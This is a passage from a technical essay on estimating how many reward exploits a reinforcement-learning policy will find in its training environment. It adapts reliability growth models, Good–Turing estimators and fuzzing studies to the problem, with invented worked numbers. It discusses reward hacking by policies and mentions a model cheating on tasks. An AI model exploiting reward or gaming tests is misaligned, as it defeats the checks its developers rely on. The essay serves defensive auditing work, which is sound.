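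The reply works only if discoveries arrive steadily, which requires exploits at many different stages so that a few come into reach at a time. Smooth improvement in each skill isn't enough. Take the invented policy from earlier, whose chance of producing an exploit starts at one in a million and doubles every 20 steps. If 20 exploits all follow this path, the policy will find about one of them in the first 60 steps and 16 between steps 79 and 166. The log then has a long quiet period followed by a burst, even though the underlying growth is smooth.

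Shared prerequisites make this less likely. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes file formats that begin with a "magic number", which a test input must get right to reach the interesting parts of a program. Similarly, learning to find and edit the test files could bring a group of exploits within a policy's reach at once. The four complicated exploit types that appeared late in EleutherAI's experiment may be an example.

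Böhme also discusses Rushby's objection to forecasting from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior is continuous, but a program may behave quite differently on an untested input. Böhme replies that modern estimators don't assume continuity and that typical programs don't resemble the contrived counterexamples. This is a good answer for a fixed testing process, and experiments with the estimators have been promising. But the standard methods assume that every test comes from the same probability distribution. When a test's outcome depends on a changing state, Böhme suggests restoring the same state before each test. For a policy, this means freezing it, which excludes the growth that the team wants to forecast.

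A team can check its log for past bursts, but a short log without one is only weak evidence that bursts are rare. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n per trial (Miller, 1988). Four blocks without a burst therefore can't rule out an average of three bursts every four blocks. Ruling out more than one burst every ten blocks would take 30 quiet blocks, and even that assumes bursts don't become more likely as the policy improves.

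## Which modified models allow for a changing tester, and how far do they help?

Engineers have modified reliability growth models to handle test teams that expand, programs that grow and testers who learn. A team auditing an environment could use these modifications, or avoid needing them by freezing the policy. Nobody designed the modified models for reward exploits, and the worked examples below use invented numbers.

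### Correcting the clock

Testing-effort models, which Shigeru Yamada and colleagues developed in the 1980s, replace elapsed time with the effort spent on testing. If W(t) is the total effort by time t, the Goel–Okumoto curve becomes

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bW(t)))

Musa's execution time works the same way, with processor time as the effort. The number of rollouts already measures how much a policy has searched, so W would also have to reflect how well it searches. W can do this if training multiplies every exploit's discovery rate by the same factor. Each rollout then adds that factor to W, so a rollout counts as two if the policy has become twice as fast at finding exploits.

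The earlier log of 3, 5, 8 and 9 discoveries shows how well this can work. It came from a pool of 32 exploits, and each exploit's discovery rate doubled every block, from 0.1 in the first to 0.8 in the fourth. Goel–Okumoto had given no finite estimate of the pool. Adding up the rates puts the clock at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 at the ends of the four blocks. On this clock, discoveries fall from 30 per unit in the first block to 11 in the fourth, so the slowdown becomes visible. Goel–Okumoto now estimates a pool of 33, which differs from the true 32 only because the log contains whole numbers.

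The corrected clock removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The approximate 95% interval for the Jelinski–Moranda estimate runs from 25, which would mean that nothing is left, to about 130. The estimate also depends heavily on how fast the team thinks the policy improved:

| Assumed growth in speed per block | Clock readings | Estimated pool | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 | 101 | 76 |
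| 100% (correct) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 | 33 | 8 |
| 200% | 0.1, 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 | 26 | 1 |

All three versions match every count to within two exploits, so the team can't tell from the log which is right. It needs a separate measure of how quickly the policy finds exploits. The team could plant exploits in a test environment that the policy never trains on, and record how many rollouts each saved version of the policy takes to find them. A general benchmark wouldn't be enough, because we can't tell from the modest gains that Zarov and colleagues' model made on such benchmarks whether it had become 10% faster at finding exploits or ten times faster.

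Even a good measure leaves three sources of error. Training can make some exploits easier to find and others harder, so no single factor will be right for all of them. A forecast also depends on the policy's future speed. In the example, the fitted model predicts about six discoveries in block five if the speed doubles again, but about four if it stays the same. Finally, the estimate leaves out exploits that the policy can't yet produce. If the environment contained 20 more of these, the estimate would still be 33.

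### Letting the rate rise or jump

S-shaped models build the tester's learning into the formula. In the delayed S-shaped curve described earlier, which Yamada, Ohba and Osaki studied in the 1980s, each fault's discovery rate at time t is

b²t / (1 + bt)

The rate starts at zero and rises towards b. Ohba's inflection S-shaped model instead uses the rate b/(1 + ψe^(−bt)), where a larger ψ means a slower start. Ohba intended it for programs in which some faults stay hidden until testers have removed others.

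These models need no data beyond the log, but they assume that learning follows a particular curve and then levels off. The delayed S-shaped model fits the observed counts of 3, 5, 8 and 9 well, with expected counts of 2.4, 5.9, 7.9 and 8.8. But it estimates a total pool of about 107 exploits, which leaves about 82 still to be found, when the true number is seven. The estimate is too high because the policy's speed kept doubling while the model's learning curve was already starting to level off.

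Change-point models allow one sudden change, at time τ (tau). Before τ, the curve is an ordinary Goel–Okumoto curve with rate b₁. Afterwards, the rate is b₂:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁τ − b₂(t − τ)))

The team can set τ to the date of a known event, such as the start of a new training stage, or estimate it from the log, though this adds a parameter to the fit.

Suppose the log of 16, 8, 4 and 2 discoveries continues with 11 in block five because 20 more exploits have come within reach. A model with a change in rate after block four can fit the burst only as faster searching of the old pool. Its best fit is a pool of 41 exploits, all found by the policy, although 11 of the 52 actually within reach are still undiscovered.

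Adding a second pool at τ works better. The extra term is

a₂(1 − e^(−b(t − τ)))

where a₂ is the number of newly reachable exploits. If they are as easy to find as the old ones, the model attributes one of the 11 discoveries to the old pool and ten to a new group of 20, which gives the correct total of 52. But if each new exploit had an 80% chance of discovery per block instead of 50%, the same ten discoveries would imply a group of only 12 or 13. The team would need several more blocks from an unchanged policy to tell these cases apart. Either kind of change-point model can also explain a jump only after it has happened, so the forecast still depends on there being no further jumps.

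### Refilling the pool

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models software that developers update continually, so that new vulnerabilities arrive while people and AI tools are finding old ones. Writing U for the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, the rate of change is

U′ = η − kλU − χ

Here η (eta) is the rate at which new vulnerabilities enter the software, λ is the ordinary discovery rate for each vulnerability, and k is an AI acceleration factor. χ (chi) is the rate at which vulnerabilities disappear without anyone finding them, for example when developers delete old code.

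If χ is zero and the other quantities stay constant, U settles at η/(kλ), and discoveries then arrive at the rate η, however good the search is. Suppose two exploits enter an environment per block and λ is 0.5. The environment settles at four undiscovered exploits and two discoveries per block. If the policy then searches twice as fast, discoveries jump to four per block but fall back to two as the number undiscovered shrinks from four to two, so the faster search produces only two extra discoveries in total.

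The model therefore gives a team reason to doubt that a burst of discoveries will last, or that a steady flow of them proves the pool of exploits is large. For a policy in training, η would have to include exploits the policy becomes able to find as well as those that arrive with new tasks, and a team can't tell the two apart from a log of steady discoveries.

Faghani suggests estimating k by comparing AI-assisted testing with the usual workflow, and η from how often developers release new code and how many defects past releases contained. So far, the evidence comes only from simulations of 260 connected systems, with k between 1 and 10. The simulations cover what happens when discoveries arrive faster than repairs, but the model has not been tested against real discovery data.

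New exploits can also come from the patches themselves. Suppose the team patches each exploit immediately and each patch opens a new one with probability ρ (rho). With N exploits at the start and a discovery rate of φ for each, the expected curve is

m(t) = (N/(1 − ρ)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − ρ)φt))

If N is 32 and ρ is 0.2, the team will eventually make 40 discoveries. The result is a Goel–Okumoto curve with a larger total and a lower rate, so the team can't estimate ρ from the log alone. This hardly affects forecasts of future discoveries, but it does affect estimates of how many exploits exist now. A forecast of ten more discoveries would mean that eight exploits exist now and patches will create two. To estimate ρ, the team has to record which new exploits depend on an earlier patch.

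### Repair in the long run

A team might settle for knowing that it will find every exploit eventually. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a result of this kind for attacks on AI systems, and it allows the chance of discovery to change over time. Suppose that in round t, whatever has happened before, an open attack has at least a chance qₜ of being found and repaired. The probability that it is still open after n rounds is then at most

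(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

This falls to zero if the sum q₁ + q₂ + … grows without limit. An exploit will therefore eventually be found even if its chance of discovery keeps declining, as long as the decline is slow enough. With chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that an exploit remains open after 99 rounds is 1%. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves in every round, the exploit has an 81% chance of never being found. A policy that increasingly concentrates on one profitable exploit could make the chances of finding all the others decline this quickly.

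The result also requires repairs to work and to last. The proof still holds, with a lower qₜ, if a patch sometimes fails, but not if a later update reopens the exploit. An exploit that is out of reach has a qₜ of zero, so the team would have to assume that training will eventually bring it within reach.

Majumdar and Chavan show that for a fixed set of N attacks, each with at least a chance ε (epsilon) of repair in every round, the expected time to repair them all is at most N/ε. Their proof doesn't give a forecast by itself, because a team auditing an environment knows neither N nor ε. And if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, each attack may eventually be closed even though some attack is open at every moment.

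Broader patches can greatly reduce the time needed to close every exploit. In an example from Majumdar and Chavan, an environment has six methods with six variants each, and each round tries one attack at random. Closing all 36 variants takes about 150 rounds on average if each patch closes a single variant, but about 15 if each patch closes a whole method.

### Good–Turing estimation

The models so far assume a formula for how discovery rates vary or change. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) instead applies an approach from ecology to software testing. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses the species seen only once to learn about those not yet seen.

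The central formula, due to Good and Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new species:

f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n observations. To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the observations. The last one is new only if its species appears nowhere else in the sample. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so the chance that it is new is f₁/n.

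For exploits, the observations are rollouts. In the invented log of 16, 8, 4 and 2 discoveries, a team that left its exploits open would have seen about 5.5 of them exactly once on average. Dividing by the four blocks gives an estimated discovery rate of 1.4 per block. This estimate is correct for a pool of 32 exploits, where two remain undiscovered, each with a rate of 0.69 per block.

The formula doesn't assume that exploits are equally easy to find, but it needs a count of how often the policy used each one. It won't work for a team that patches exploits immediately, because every exploit then appears only once. In this example the team would get an estimate of 7.5 per block, which is just the average of its past discoveries. The formula also covers only the next stretch of searching by the same policy, so it doesn't account for exploits that the policy becomes able to find later.

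A rollout that uses several new exploits at once can distort the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address the same problem in fuzzing, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. An input that enters a new part of the program can reach hundreds of pieces of code for the first time. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that reached code no other input reached, rather than the pieces of code.

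In one 24-hour run on the FreeType font library, 425 pieces of code had been reached exactly once, but by only 59 inputs. Over as many further inputs as the run had already used, 58 reached new code, so the count of inputs was an almost perfect forecast. Across eight programs, the typical error from counting inputs was about a fifth of the original formula's.

Those inputs came from a fuzzer that Lee and Böhme had stopped from learning. The estimates were also much less accurate for bugs than for code. On four programs, they were roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding a new bug, because most new code contains no bug. A team that counts exploits directly avoids this second problem if it can recognise them.

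### Adaptive bias in fuzzing

Most modern fuzzers do learn. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves each input that reaches new code as a seed, then alters its seeds to make later inputs. Each new seed changes what the fuzzer is likely to find next. The resulting error in a statistical estimate is called *adaptive bias*.

Böhme initially ran a coverage-guided fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias even though the fuzzer learns. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the risk for those that do. An engineer who relied on these estimators could stop testing long before reaching the target risk, which would actually take orders of magnitude more time.

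The invented policy that doubles its speed shows why the estimate is too low. If all 32 exploits are left open, the policy will have used about 10.7 of them exactly once by the end of block four, so Good–Turing gives 2.7 discoveries per block. The true rate at that point is 5.7, because about seven exploits are still undiscovered and each has a rate of 0.8 per block. Good–Turing gives a lower figure because it averages over all four blocks, and the policy was slower in the first three.

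Using only recent data creates a different problem, because the same formula then counts exploits that the policy used only in earlier blocks as unseen. Applied to block four alone, it therefore gives 11.5, twice the true rate. A shorter window also contains fewer observations.

Böhme and colleagues introduced two kinds of estimator to correct for adaptive bias, which Lee and Böhme later tested on eight programs. The Reset estimator counts only the code reached once since a recent seed was added. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each seed and averages them, giving more weight to the seeds that the fuzzer chooses more often:

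Σ qₛ × f₁,ₛ/nₛ

For seed s, qₛ is the chance that the fuzzer chooses it, nₛ is the number of times it has done so, and f₁,ₛ is the number of pieces of code reached exactly once from it. Lee and Böhme also tried a version that counts inputs instead of pieces of code. They compared each estimate with the discovery rate in further fuzzing:

| Estimator | Typical error | Range across the eight programs |
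|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | 71 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting inputs | 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

The typical errors are averages on a logarithmic scale. The overestimates arise partly because the fuzzer keeps adding seeds it has not yet tried, and the estimator gives each one a high default value. A team that made a separate estimate for each new version of its policy would have a similar problem, because each version produces few rollouts before the next update.

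Forecasts of future discovery have done better. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, divide a campaign into overlapping windows, in each of which the fuzzer changes relatively little. After 100 hours, for example, their last window starts at about hour 52. They shuffle the observations within each window, make a refined Good–Turing estimate of the discovery rate U, and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

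log U(t) = c + s log t

The new method also assumes that this line, with intercept c and slope s, continues into the future. Liyanage and colleagues tested the method on 30 week-long campaigns for each of five programs, against an older method from ecology that ignores adaptive bias. When they forecast ahead by half the length of the campaign so far, the average error on a logarithmic scale was between 0.07 and 0.9, compared with 0.2 to 2.9 for the older method. On one of the five programs, the new method was mostly no better.

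They also forecast up to three times the length of the campaign so far, and the error usually grew little as the forecasts reached further ahead. But with a week of data, they could make forecasts that long only from campaigns of 25 or 37.5 hours. When they predicted when discovery would slow to a target rate, the fuzzer was typically still finding new code at 1.4 to 2.4 times that rate at the predicted time.

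None of these tests compares an estimate with a known total. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes this comparison, using ten generated programs in which all code is reachable by design. It is a registered report, so it describes the planned experiment but contains no results.

A proposed rule, which still has to be checked, is that estimates become reliable once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. From then on, the number unseen should be no larger than the number seen once. The invented log of 16, 8, 4 and 2 has passed this point, with about six exploits used once and eight used twice. The rule holds if only two exploits remain unseen, but fails if another 20 are out of reach, because the total unseen is then 22, far more than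 the six used once.

### Why a policy is harder to correct for than a fuzzer

A fuzzer's search changes only when it adds a new seed, and each addition is recorded, so a campaign is a series of short searches that each satisfy the usual assumptions. A policy also stays the same between updates, but an update can change its behaviour on every task, and the developers can't list those changes the way they could list new seeds.

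Fuzzers favour new behaviour by saving an input only if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, whereas training rewards a policy for repeating an exploit that already works. Böhme and colleagues describe adaptive bias as an increase in the chance of finding a given error, but training can raise or lower the chance of finding a given exploit.

The most important difference between fuzzers and policies is that a policy's training can turn an exploit with practically no chance of appearing into a common one, as EleutherAI's checkpoints showed. For a fuzzer, learning changes how soon it reaches code. Attanayake and colleagues point out that a coverage-guided fuzzer and one that ignores coverage could reach the same code given unlimited time. The corrections for fuzzers deal with a tester that speeds up, so they may help when a policy finds exploits sooner, but not when training brings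 new exploits within its reach.

A log of 30 exploits also provides far less data than the programs that Liyanage and colleagues tested, which contain between 700 and about 27,500 blocks of code to discover. A straight line fitted to 30 discoveries could have almost any slope.

### Searching with frozen policies

The remaining option is to stop the policy from changing while it searches. The design proposed below combines ideas from fuzzing and from the experiments on training, and its performance is unknown.

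During training, the team saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint then searches the same copy of the environment, with every exploit left open and no further training. Because the searcher is fixed, the team can fit a separate curve to each checkpoint:

m(s) = N(x)(1 − e^(−φ(x)s))

Here s is the number of rollouts in the search and x is a measure of the checkpoint's capability, such as its success with planted exploits. N(x) is the number of exploits the checkpoint can reach, and φ(x) is the rate at which it discovers each one. A single log from a changing policy mixes the effects of N(x) and φ(x), but the team can estimate both if each checkpoint runs a long enough search.

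The second stage models how they change. The simplest choice might be a straight line for reach and exponential growth for speed:

N(x) = ν₀ + ν₁x and φ(x) = φ₀e^(βx)

Suppose three checkpoints, equally far apart in capability, have 16, 24 and 32 exploits within reach. A straight line through these counts predicts 40 for the next checkpoint. If the team has already found the first 32, it should expect eight new ones.

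Each search has to run long enough for its discovery curve to start flattening. If the first checkpoint has a 30% chance per block of finding each of its 16 exploits, it might find 5, 3, 2 and 2 in the first four blocks. That log would fail Laplace's trend test, so the team would ignore an estimate from it. After eight blocks, the checkpoint would have found about 15 exploits and the log would pass easily. At 5,000 rollouts per block and 256 per training step, eight blocks would use as many rollouts as 156 training steps. Fitting all the checkpoints together would reduce the number of rollouts needed from each, but only by relying more on the assumed shapes of N(x) and φ(x).

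Freezing a checkpoint also doesn't undo the effects of earlier training. A late checkpoint may still use one exploit in most of its rollouts. The team could close that exploit in the test copy, but the policy may then switch to another. Training has also reinforced the exploits that earned reward, so a checkpoint will find those unusually quickly, and a model that assumes equal discovery rates would fit poorly. If the team instead leaves every exploit open, it can use counts of repeat uses to see how unequal the rates are and to make Good–Turing estimates for each checkpoint.

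The forecast for the next checkpoint remains an extrapolation. In the example, eight new discoveries are expected in four blocks. If a new skill brought 20 extra exploits within reach, each with a 60% chance of being found per block, the total would be about 27. The exploit types that appeared late in EleutherAI's experiment suggest that such jumps can happen. SimHack's predictions carried over to a larger model, which is encouraging, but they covered when a known hack would spread, not the discovery of new ones.

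Searching the same environment with a stronger model could partly replace the extrapolation. The stronger model may find exploits that the policy can't yet produce, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on tasks where Sonnet 4 had failed. Its discoveries would give the team a lower limit on what a more capable policy might find. They would not show when the policy will be able to use those exploits, and a model with different training may miss others that the policy later learns to use.

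The team can test the whole method by fitting it to the early checkpoints, forecasting what a later one finds, and scoring the results like any other sequence of forecasts. A run with five or six checkpoints gives only two or three forecasts, so a convincing test would need many runs across different environments.
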